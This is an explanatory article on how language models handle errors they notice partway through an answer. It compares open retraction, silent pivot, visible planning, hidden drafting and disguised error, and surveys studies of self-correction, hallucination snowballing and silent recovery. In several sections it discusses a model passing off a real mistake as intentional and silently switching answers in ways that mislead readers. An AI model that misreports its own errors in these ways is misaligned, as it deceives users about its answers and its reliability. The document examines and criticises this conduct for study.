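# How a language model should handle an error it discovers partway through its own answer

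## Committed text and the ways to respond to an error in it

A large language model writes its answer in order, so partway through it may produce a calculation that contradicts its opening line, which the reader may already have read. The model can then say openly that the opening was wrong, or continue with the correct content without mentioning the opening. It could also have avoided the situation by working the question out in front of the reader before stating a conclusion, or by drafting in text the reader does not normally see. These four responses differ in honesty and in the burden they place on the reader. A fifth, which no one recommends, is to pretend the mistake was intentional.

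### Writing one token at a time

The unit of the text is the token, a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the next step on the result. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. In the standard formula, which *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a text of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

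$$P(\text{text}) = P(x_1) \cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token, $x_2$ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a model is asked whether 2,021 is a prime number, and its distribution for the first token of the answer gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" a probability of 0.4. The answer will open with "Yes" in four runs out of ten, even though the model ranks "No" higher. The model then writes the rest of the answer as the continuation of a text that begins with "Yes". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this property "causal commitment", meaning that the model cannot roll back an early local error, and the error may spread through the reasoning that follows.

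The example is hard for a model that answers first and checks later. Checking by hand means trying the primes up to the square root of 2,021, which is just under 45. There are fourteen of them, from 2 to 43, and only the last divides 2,021 (43 × 47 = 2,021). A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has to do something equivalent inside the network before it writes any working. If it opens with "Yes" and then tests the primes in order, it won't find the factor until the last one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, makes the general point that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach halfway, so it must get everything right on the first try.

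Committed text is the part of an answer that the model has produced and cannot delete. Most chat services show this text as the model writes it, because long answers take longer to generate and users would otherwise be left looking at an empty screen. Anthropic's interface, for example, can send an answer in small pieces as they appear. A company could instead hold the answer back until it was complete, but an answer that began with "Yes" would still begin with "Yes" when the reader saw it.

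Some experimental designs let a model revise text it has already written. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several passes. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that they can mask a doubtful token again and replace it in a later pass. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* proposes checkpoints at which a system erases and rewrites an unstable stretch of reasoning. *Reviser* (2026), a small research model, writes with cursor actions, one of which is Delete. Its developers planted a stray token at the cursor, as if the model had just typed it, and measured the probability that the next action would be Delete. For planted repetitions, the probability was between 0.82 and 0.87 in the versions trained to correct themselves, and zero in a comparable model without that training. In ordinary use, though, these versions most often deleted commas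 and words like "the" and "and", and the developers describe the effect as local clean-up rather than evidence of better text. The result does not suggest that the model would go back and remove a wrong "Yes". Autoregressive models that cannot delete their output remain the dominant design.

### What counts as realizing an error

In behavioural terms, a model realizes an error when it goes on to write that the earlier statement was wrong or replaces it with different content. Researchers can count this behaviour without deciding whether anything in the model amounts to awareness. The definition excludes cases where the text contains evidence of an error but the model does neither. For example, a model might write "43 × 47 = 2,021" and conclude in the next sentence that 2,021 is prime.

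Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use a narrower definition, in which a retraction is a model's immediate acknowledgment that its answer is incorrect or does not fully meet the request, whether or not a correct answer follows. Their experiments also distinguish realizing an error from being able to recognize it elsewhere. In one example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton". They keep such a wrong answer only if the same model, asked separately where the person was born or what the person does, gives replies that contradict it. They then let the model continue from the wrong answer and examine what it writes next. A model can thus have the information that would expose its mistake and not use it. A related failure is the self-correction blind spot, in which a model does not correct an error in its own output but corrects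 the same error when it comes from someone else.

Other researchers search for telltale phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts an attempt at a problem as backtracking if it contains any of thirteen phrases, including "Wait", "Actually", "Hold on" and "I made a mistake". By that measure, 1,584 of 4,550 attempts (about 35%) at questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, contained backtracking. Of those attempts, 83% ran past 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the rest. Length and backtracking are hard to separate here, because a longer attempt has more chances to contain one of the phrases.

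A word search like this can be fairly accurate about what it catches. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 random matches from a similar list, in which 94% were judged to be genuine self-correction or recalculation. The other 6% were harmless phrases such as "let me rewrite". But a model that recalculates hasn't necessarily found a mistake, since it may write "Wait", check a correct step and confirm it. A word search also misses any correction that the model makes without comment.

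### One question, five answers

In an **open retraction**, the model says in its answer that an earlier part of the answer was wrong. Asked whether 2,021 is prime, it might write, "Yes, 2,021 is prime. Checking the possible factors, I find that 43 × 47 = 2,021. My first answer was wrong, because 2,021 is not prime." The reader has to read a false statement and two sentences correcting it, but knows at the end which claim to accept.

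A **silent pivot** gives the corrected content without saying that the earlier text was wrong: "Yes. Testing the possible factors gives 43 × 47 = 2,021, which makes 2,021 a composite number." Everything after "Yes" is true, but it contradicts the "Yes", so the reader has to notice the conflict and decide which statement is the final answer. Readers can do this only if they read past "Yes" and know that "composite" means "not prime".

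Real models produce both. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, used another model to insert an error into that opening, and then had the first model continue as though it had written all of it. The corrections ranged from implicit ones, in which the solution simply proceeds with the right figure, to explicit ones. In one explicit case, the model wrote that the discount in the problem was 30%, not 50%, and added, "Let's correct this and recalculate." The implicit corrections shown in the paper come from the three smallest of the seven models and the explicit ones from the four largest, though with so few examples this may be an accident of selection.

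The line between the two is not sharp. "However, 43 × 47 = 2,021" marks a change of direction without explicitly retracting the "Yes". An open retraction also doesn't guarantee that the next attempt is right. In widely shared replies about a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, chatbots retracted one wrong symbol and then offered another.

**Planning before answering** means working through the problem in view of the reader before stating any conclusion. The answer might begin: "To test whether 2,021 is prime, we only need to try dividing it by the primes up to 43. None of those from 2 to 41 divides it, but 43 × 47 = 2,021, so it is not prime." The model has not already said "Yes", so it has nothing to retract. The reader waits longer for the conclusion and has to read or skip the working first.

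In **hidden drafting**, the model works through the problem and corrects its errors in text that is separate from the answer and that the user usually does not read. Asked whether 2,021 is prime, the model may write there that it looks prime, try possible factors, find 43 × 47 and change its conclusion. The answer then contains only "No. 2,021 = 43 × 47."

Both methods have to come before the model writes "Yes." After that, the model can still plan the rest of its answer, but if the "Yes" is wrong, it can only retract the word or pivot away from it.

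That situation can also tempt a model into a **disguised error**, a real mistake that it presents as intentional, for instance as a lesson, a test or a joke. The model might answer, "Yes. Or so it seems! In fact 43 × 47 = 2,021. I said yes to show how easily one is misled." The reader gets the right answer and learns that "Yes" was wrong, but the explanation of why the model wrote "Yes" is false. The wording alone doesn't show whether an error is disguised, because the same explanation could be true if the model had worked out the factors and planned the false start as a teaching device before writing "Yes".

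### The visible answer and the reasoning trace

Many current systems separate a model's working from its answer, and hidden drafting depends on this separation. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace. The trace may be visible to the reader, as when a model plans in the answer itself, or it may be in a separate part of the output. In Anthropic's system, "thinking" blocks come before the text blocks that make up the response. In an example from the company's guide, which finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the thinking block uses three divisions with remainder to get 21, and the text block then presents the result.

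The model writes both the trace and the answer token by token. It cannot delete a wrong "Yes" from either, so it has to correct the error in the text that follows. If the error is in the trace, though, no reader has relied on it. How much of the trace a user can see depends on the product. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return no thinking text by default. Developers pay for the hidden tokens either way.

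The strongest models now normally draft this way. Developers cannot switch thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. They can on Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort settings, and some older models think only on request. Even when thinking is permanently on, the model decides how much of it a question needs and may skip it for a request that looks simple, such as "Is 2,021 prime?"

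Fast modes often skip the draft. ChatGPT offers a range of levels from Instant to Extra High. According to a University of Colorado guide for staff, Instant replies within seconds without reasoning step by step, whereas High may take a minute or more because it works through the problem first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a single model now powered both the instant responses and the deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, so the same network may answer the prime question with or without a draft, depending on a setting. Users increasingly make this choice themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Instant no longer switches automatically to a higher thinking level in business and university workspaces, except those set up for specialized medical use.

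A reasoning trace does not always end before the answer starts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a response may begin while ChatGPT continues thinking, with more detail to follow. A model that works this way can commit to an opening line and contradict it in its reasoning a few seconds later, so it again has to deal with an error in committed text.

### Slips, false facts, wrong conclusions and actions

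How much an error matters depends on what kind it is. A slip of wording, such as a doubled "the" or a misspelt name, barely affects the reader, and a model that announced each one would be tiresome to read. Slips stop being trivial when they change the content. One of the errors that Silver and colleagues had inserted into solutions was a shifted decimal point that turned 1.5 into 15, which in a dose of medicine would be a tenfold overdose.

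A false fact, such as the wrong birthplace for a politician, is harder for the reader to catch because nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. People may also repeat it elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the examples of errors in execution include incorrect medication dosages and damaging inaccuracies about a person that social media may amplify (OpenAI, 2025).

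A reader can check a wrong conclusion, like the "Yes" about 2,021, if the working is there, but the model may already have built on it. After calling 2,021 prime, the model may go on to state that the number's only divisors are 1 and 2,021, and it then has to retract both claims.

The most serious case is an action the model has already taken with a tool, such as a program that edits files or sends messages. Such actions can occur partway through an answer, since a single turn in Anthropic's system may contain several tool calls and their results before the final text. OpenAI's 2025 document also had an example of this, in which an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as one reason that models now take more consequential actions in the world. A written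 correction does not undo an action's effects outside the conversation. If a model that had written "Yes" also used a tool to add 2,021 to a file of prime numbers, correcting the answer in the chat would leave the file wrong until someone, or the model itself, removed the entry.

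## What honesty and the reader's time require

If a model is asked whether 2,021 is prime and starts its answer with "Yes", it has made a mistake rather than told a lie, because it had not yet worked out that 43 × 47 = 2,021. Once it has written out the factors, it can correct the error, so honesty becomes an issue.

### Three tests of honesty

After finding an error, the model can mislead the reader in three ways. It can assert a falsehood by stating something that its own working contradicts. It can leave a reasonable reader with a false impression even though every new sentence is true. Or it can fail to correct a falsehood by letting an earlier claim stand after finding grounds to reject it. The reader may end up with a wrong belief about the number or about the model's own work, such as how carefully it checked.

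The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes "lying by commission", which means saying something intentionally untrue, from "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Both definitions depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a language model. The three tests avoid that problem because they depend only on what the model has written and what a reader would conclude from it.

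| Response | Asserts a falsehood after finding the error? | Leaves a false impression? | Fails to correct an earlier falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open retraction | No | No | No |
| Silent pivot | No | Yes, for readers who miss the change | Yes |
| Planning before answering | No | No | No, as it has stated no conclusion yet |
| Hidden drafting | No | Possibly, about how sure the model is | No, as the error is not in the answer |
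| Disguised error | Yes, about why it wrote "Yes" | Yes, about its reliability | No, as the reader learns that "Yes" was wrong |

An open retraction is adequate only if the model also withdraws whatever it built on the error. If the model plans in view of the reader, it can't take back the planning it has shown, so it needs to correct a wrong step in that planning like any other error.

Disguising the error is the only response in which the model adds a new falsehood after finding the old one. It may leave the reader less misinformed about the arithmetic than a silent pivot would, since it makes clear that 2,021 is not prime. But a reader who believes the explanation will think the model had the right answer all along, and may check its next answer less carefully.

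### Whether a silent pivot is deceptive

A defender of the silent pivot can point out that it hides nothing, since the "Yes" and the factors are both there and anyone who reads to the end can see that they conflict. People also change their position in conversation without saying so, and listeners usually go by the latest statement.

A contradiction shows only that one of two statements is wrong. A reader can check 2,021 by multiplying 43 by 47, but most claims can't be checked that way. If an answer gives a politician's birthplace as Chicago in the first paragraph and New York in the fourth, the reader can't tell from the text whether the model corrected itself or made a new mistake. Some readers won't see the conflict, because they stop after the first line or forward only the opening to a colleague.

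A model that silently switches to the right answer may not intend to deceive, but it still misleads readers who miss the change. Readers who notice must work out which claim is right, which the model could have told them in one sentence. The problem is more serious when the change is harder to see. "However, 43 × 47 = 2,021" at least warns the reader that something has changed. "As noted above, 2,021 is composite" is much worse, because the model hadn't said this earlier and is now making a false statement about its own text.

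### Whether a model asserts anything in a hidden draft

To assert something is to offer it to someone as true, so that they can rely on it. By that standard, a model that writes "2,021 looks prime" in a hidden draft and then abandons the guess has asserted nothing to the user. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of such drafts. It says it withholds the full text because it may include content that breaks the company's rules, such as reasoning about forbidden answers, and because competitors could learn from it.

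A summary is different because the product shows it to the user as an account of what the model did, so an inaccurate one can mislead. Researchers and developers with access to the full draft may also rely on it, though they usually treat it as evidence about the model. Such drafts may not faithfully reflect the computation behind an answer.

The draft also affects what the model should tell the reader. Suppose that in the draft the model recalls two doses for a medicine, 1.5 mg and 15 mg, finds no way to decide between them and picks 1.5 mg. If the answer then gives 1.5 mg without qualification, it leaves a false impression of certainty, even if the figure happens to be right. In the prime number example, the model may have guessed wrong at first, but the multiplication removed any doubt, so the reader loses nothing by not hearing about the guess. The answer should mention any doubt that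 remains at the end and leave out the discarded attempts, which would only take time to read.

### The case for saying nothing

Some corrections also waste the reader's time. OpenAI advises its models against uninformative or redundant text because users have to wait for it and read it, and developers generally pay for it by the token. A recipe with six retractions in it would be hard to follow. A reader who sees "I was wrong" may also start to doubt the parts of the answer that are right, or give up a true claim that the model mistook for an error.

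Some slips don't need mentioning, such as a doubled "the". The 2025 Model Spec has an example of a pointless correction, although the model is correcting the user and not itself. A user writes that Massachusetts is their favourite state, and the model replies that it is, more precisely, a commonwealth. OpenAI rates that reply as a violation because the correction is condescending and unnecessary.

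The objection about slips is sound, provided that the slip really is trivial, which a misplaced decimal point in a dose is not.

The objection that corrections clutter an answer is weaker when the error matters. A reader can take in "Correction: 2,021 is not prime" in a moment, but one who notices an unmarked contradiction has to stop, go back and work out which half to believe. Some of the alarm a correction causes is justified, because a wrong opening line gives the reader a reason to check the rest, and hiding the mistake would take that reason away. We would need experiments with readers to find out whether they react more strongly than they should.

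If a model always marks its important corrections, a reader who finds an unmarked contradiction knows that the model probably overlooked it. The reader can't infer this if the model marks only some of them, because the contradiction could also be a silent correction.

### An illustrative rule for marking a correction

A simple calculation can show when a marked correction is worth the reader's time. It compares an open retraction with a silent pivot, and it uses five quantities:

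- *p* is the chance that the suspected error is real.
- *m* is the chance that a reader misses an unmarked change.
- *H* is the harm to a reader who keeps a false claim.
- *F* is the harm to a reader who drops a true claim.
- *R* is the cost of reading the correction.

All three losses are measured in seconds of the reader's time, so a harm of 100 is one the reader would spend 100 seconds to avoid. We assume that every reader adopts a marked correction, and that a reader who notices an unmarked change also adopts the new claim.

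If the model marks the correction, every reader spends *R* on it. If the original claim was in fact true, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, every reader also drops a true claim. The expected cost is

$$R + (1-p)F$$

If the model pivots silently, a share *m* of readers keep the original claim, which harms them if it was false. The rest adopt the new claim, which harms them if the original was true. The expected cost is

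$$m \cdot pH + (1-m)(1-p)F$$

Marking pays when its expected cost is the lower of the two, and that condition simplifies to

$$m \times \big(pH - (1-p)F\big) > R$$

Suppose the model is 90% sure of the error (*p* = 0.9), 30% of readers would miss an unmarked change (*m* = 0.3), and the correction takes 5 seconds to read (*R* = 5). If a wrong belief in either direction wastes 100 seconds of the reader's time (*H* = *F* = 100), the left side is 0.3 × (90 − 10) = 24. This exceeds 5, so the model should mark the correction. For a typo that wastes only 2 seconds either way (*H* = *F* = 2), the left side is 0.3 × (1.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, so the model should fix the typo without comment or leave it alone. With the same *p*, *m* and *R*, marking is worthwhile when the harm exceeds about 21 seconds. If the correction takes only 1 second to read, that threshold falls to about 4 seconds.

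The harm of keeping a false claim and the harm of dropping a true one are often unequal. Suppose a model calls a wild mushroom safe to eat, then comes to think there is a 20% chance that it is poisonous. Keeping the claim if it is false could mean a day or more of illness, say 100,000 seconds, while dropping it if it is true means ten minutes spent cooking something else, or 600 seconds. The left side is then 0.3 × (0.2 × 100,000 − 0.8 × 600) = 5,856. The model should correct itself honestly by saying it is no longer sure the mushroom is safe, even though its first statement was probably right.

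The part in brackets, *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*, also determines whether the model should change its claim at all. If it is negative, readers are better off with the original claim, and even an unmarked change would harm them. So a model that is too unsure of an error for marking to help is also too unsure to change its claim. An unmarked change is better only when marking would bring little benefit, which happens when little is at stake, the two risks nearly cancel out, or almost everyone will notice the change anyway.

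The numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that every reader adopts a marked correction. If only a share *a* of readers adopt it, *m* in the rule becomes *a* + *m* − 1, the increase in adoption that marking brings. With *a* = 0.9, the first example gives 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is still more than 5. Marking an error also helps the reader judge the model's reliability, a benefit the rule leaves out. The rule cannot justify disguising an error, because it compares only two ways of giving the reader the corrected content, and neither adds a falsehood.

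### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec is more specific about errors. After a significant error, or an action whose side effects may surprise the user, a model should try to acknowledge the problem at once, then either fix it or ask what to do next.

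OpenAI illustrates the rule with two examples and sorts the answers into three grades. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that replies "Canberra" complies. One that writes "Sydney. Wait, no" and then gives Canberra has "minor issues", and one that stops at Sydney commits a violation. In the other example, the model is asked to solve *x* + *y* = 7 and *x* − *y* = 1. It gets *y* = 2, finds that this doesn't fit the equations, reworks the problem to reach *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, and apologizes at the end. OpenAI rates this answer as having minor issues too. An answer with a retracted error therefore ranks below one that was right from the start. This doesn't imply that the retraction was a fault, because the grade covers the whole answer, including the original mistake.

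The rule does not define a significant error, and neither example shows a model changing its answer without acknowledging the mistake. The instruction to acknowledge a significant error immediately does rule out correcting one silently. For a typo, the model has to rely on the general advice against redundant text.

The advice on length also carries less authority than the error rule. OpenAI gives each section of the document a level. The error rule is at "user" level, so only an explicit instruction can override it, while the advice on length is a "guideline", which a model may set aside because of context alone. The model should therefore still admit a significant error to a user who seems to prefer short answers. If a developer asks for output in a fixed format that a program will read, a retraction in the middle could break the program, so the model would need to find the error before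 it starts the answer.

The honesty rules, also at user level, forbid even white lies, so a model may not disguise an error just to spare the user worry. The model should also be forthright about its actions, especially where a reasonable user would find them surprising or consequential. If there is a lot to disclose, it should give the main points first and offer the details on request, which would suit a retraction that affects several earlier claims.

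OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express doubt whenever that doubt would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the doubt and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more important it is to say so. This would cover the case of the two doses. The document also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking doesn't include an answer that is wrong at first and right by the end. In one example, a model gives a flawed solution to a hard competition problem but points out an assumption it isn't sure of, and the document rates the answer as having only minor issues. It rates the same kind of wrong solution as a violation when the model delivers it with confidence.

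In its 2025 text, OpenAI prefers hidden drafting to visible planning. If a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, an answer that estimates about 100 and then explains the estimate complies. An answer that works its way to the same figure in front of the reader has minor issues. OpenAI makes an exception for hard problems when the model cannot reason in a hidden draft. The best answer may then read like an inner monologue, in which the model acknowledges mistakes and dead ends and tries again. The definition of hidden reasoning does not cover whether an answer should mention an error that the model fixed in its draft.

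OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later updates to the document in December 2025, mainly about teenage users, and in August 2026. The August update removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The removed guidance may include the advice on visible working, since OpenAI had written in March that models now learn to work before answering by means of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). If so, the document no longer gives that advice for fast modes, which answer without a draft and still need it.

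OpenAI organized the newest version of its Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and how uncertain it is. A model that hides a mistake falls short of that, but the value alone doesn't settle when or how to mention one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. That makes a reversal on honesty unlikely, but some of the wording and examples from 2025 may be out of date.

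The Model Spec is also a target, which OpenAI usually sets as much as three months ahead of how its models behave. To measure the gap, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer complies if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest, on 87%. The largest difference between models that Guo and Wolfe mention is in the part of the document that contains the error rule, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were almost 30 percentage points apart.

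These scores are weak evidence about that rule. The test has fewer than three prompts for each point, and Guo and Wolfe report results for whole parts of the document, which also cover matters such as formatting and creativity. A model can also do well without admitting a mistake, because if it answers "Canberra" straight away, it has no mistake to admit. To find out what models do after an error, researchers need answers that already contain one.

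## How often models correct their own errors in experiments

To get answers that contain an error, researchers either ask questions that a model tends to get wrong and let it keep writing, or insert an error into the model's own turn and let it continue from there. The first method produces realistic errors, but they differ from model to model. Inserting the error lets researchers test every model on the same one, though perhaps none of them would have made it. Most of these experiments count only whether the final answer is right, so a model that switches to the right answer without mentioning its error scores as well as one that openly retracts it.

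### Snowballing after a wrong "Yes" or "No"

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made on their own. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model can hardly work out in the single step that produces its first token. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the correct answer was again always no.

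Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and both models went on to justify every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and the product is 9,685. When the researchers asked about the supporting claim alone in a new session, such as whether the number is divisible by 13, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers named this pattern hallucination snowballing. In their account, the model makes further mistakes that it would not otherwise make in order to stay consistent with its first one.

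The error rates do not measure general accuracy, because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that leans towards "No" when asked about large primes fails nearly the whole set. The researchers also had the models recheck only false claims, so the experiment did not measure how often they would have rejected true ones. The researchers saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in a few cases, but gave no rate.

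Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions lowered GPT-4's error rate to 3.9% and ChatGPT's to 9.4%, but it did not stop the snowballing. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately.

The pattern has also turned up in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Some of this arises because a model that knows nothing about a topic gets everything about it wrong. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. Even these may overstate the effect of the earlier error, since neighbouring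 claims often concern the same obscure detail.

### Asking a model to check its own work

Many researchers have asked models to review and correct their own answers, with conflicting results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone was enough for models to correct themselves on general tasks. Some reported successes depended on information unavailable in real use, such as the correct answers. Others started from weaker answers than the model could have given. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training for it.

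The survey identified feedback as the bottleneck because models had trouble finding what was wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) distinguishes between detecting that there is an error, locating it and correcting it. These abilities do not improve together. In that study, a Claude model detected only 10% of errors, while the older GPT-3.5 detected 82%.

Most of this research studies models reviewing a finished answer in a later turn, so it does not show what happens when the error is a few tokens back and the model is still writing. A failure to correct an error also does not show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and did not use it.

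### The same error from the user and from the model

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these two explanations by inserting errors. In one version, the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the model's turn already begins "The answer is 3," which the model then continues. In the other, the same wrong sentence ends the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. A model that gets the answer right only in the second version must have the knowledge it needed in the first.

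The test has three sets of errors. The simplest contains 286 trivial questions like the sum above. The next has 1,313 school-level word problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 placed in the worked solution. The hardest has 448 mathematical solutions in which a language model had made a genuine error. Tsui measures the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share right after the error in the model's own turn}}{\text{share right after the same error in the user's message}}$$

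A score of 0 means the model does equally well in both versions, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own turn. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. On the word problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error came from the user and 18% when it was in their own turn. The gap was similar, at 62.8%, in tests of logical deduction and object tracking.

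Tsui also tested two Claude models, whose blind spots averaged 52.5% and 41.4%:

| Model | Questions | Right after the user's error | Right after an error in its own turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word problems | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hard mathematics | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
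| Claude Sonnet 4 | Word problems | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model, had its largest blind spot on the trivial questions, even though it can plainly compute 1 + 1. A likely reason is that "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply, so the most probable next step is to stop. A half-finished solution leaves the model more text to write, and so more chances to detect the error.

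When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. On the word problems, the share of right answers rose from 18% to 80% with "Wait" and to about 60% with "But" or "However". The models therefore had most of the ability they needed but did not use it without such a cue. Tsui traces this to training examples that rarely show a mistake followed by its correction.

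Two features of the design limit what these results show. When the error is in the user's message, the model replies in a new turn, so it can solve the problem from scratch without noticing the mistake. Tsui acknowledges that the test cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting a new turn. The "Wait" result comes from answers that all contained an error in a place the experimenter knew, whereas a system in ordinary use would have to decide when to add the word.

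### Recovering within a single answer

Silver and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment, in which another model altered the first 100 tokens of a solution. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length, and its success rate on school-level word problems fell only from 96% to 89% after the alteration. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 96% to 43%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 95% to 42%. The three smallest models normally solved about nine problems in ten, but solved about one in ten after the alteration.

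Silver and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tsui mainly because they use a different baseline. They tested whether ordinary models could recover at all, and found that the larger ones often did. Tsui compared how often models recovered with how often they were capable of recovering, and found a shortfall. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both experiments and solved fewer than half of the word problems in each (28% in Tsui's).

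Recovery can also depend on the style of the text a model is continuing. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, solved 66% of the word problems when it continued an opening of its own, but only 24% when a different model had written the opening. It seemed to start checking itself only when the text resembled its own writing.

A model can reach the right final answer without admitting its mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to count how often this happens. They took problems that Google's Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, altered one step of each solution, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Another language model then sorted the 21,238 continuations into those that reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step, those that openly corrected it, and those that followed it to a wrong answer.

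| Questions | Recovered silently | Corrected openly | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All together | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The last column is reliable because it depends mostly on whether the final answer was wrong. The split between silent and open recovery is unreliable, since the silent share of recoveries ranged from 4% to 89% when Jia and Mu reworded the judging model's instructions. They also had two people classify 500 of the continuations. The two agreed 97% of the time, and both classified many of the "open" corrections as silent. The true rate of open correction is therefore probably below 26.9%, and the silent pivot is the tested model's usual way of recovering.

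The table also suggests that the model most often corrects an error without mentioning it on easy sums, where it can get the right figure directly from the question. In a multiple-choice question it works through the options in writing, so it is more likely to reject the wrong one explicitly. As the tasks get harder, it follows the error more often. Jia and Mu checked that this was not simply because they had inserted different kinds of errors. When they altered numbers in both cases, the model still followed the error 16 times as often on a hard arithmetic task as on the word problems.

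### Changing who appears to have made the claim

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's readiness to reject a claim depends on the claim's apparent source. Chat software labels every message with a role, such as the user, the model, a tool or the system (which carries standing instructions and stored notes). The researchers varied the role attached to the error and counted open corrections directly.

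In one experiment, researchers had a model solve a problem, then inserted a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 among the model's own thoughts. They let it continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the claim. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, identify any wrong result and correct it before giving the final answer. The baseline version used this instruction alone. In the other versions, the researchers first repeated the false claim exactly, presenting it as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or a stored memory. The model passed only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

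The experiments tested 12 combinations of model and problem, covering nine models and three kinds of problem. Ten combinations showed at least one significant gain, and these gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never named the error in the baseline version but did so 87% of the time when the claim appeared as a memory. When the claim came from the user, GPT-4o went from 40% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 53% to 93%. Each figure is based on 30 problems, so one problem changes it by more than three points.

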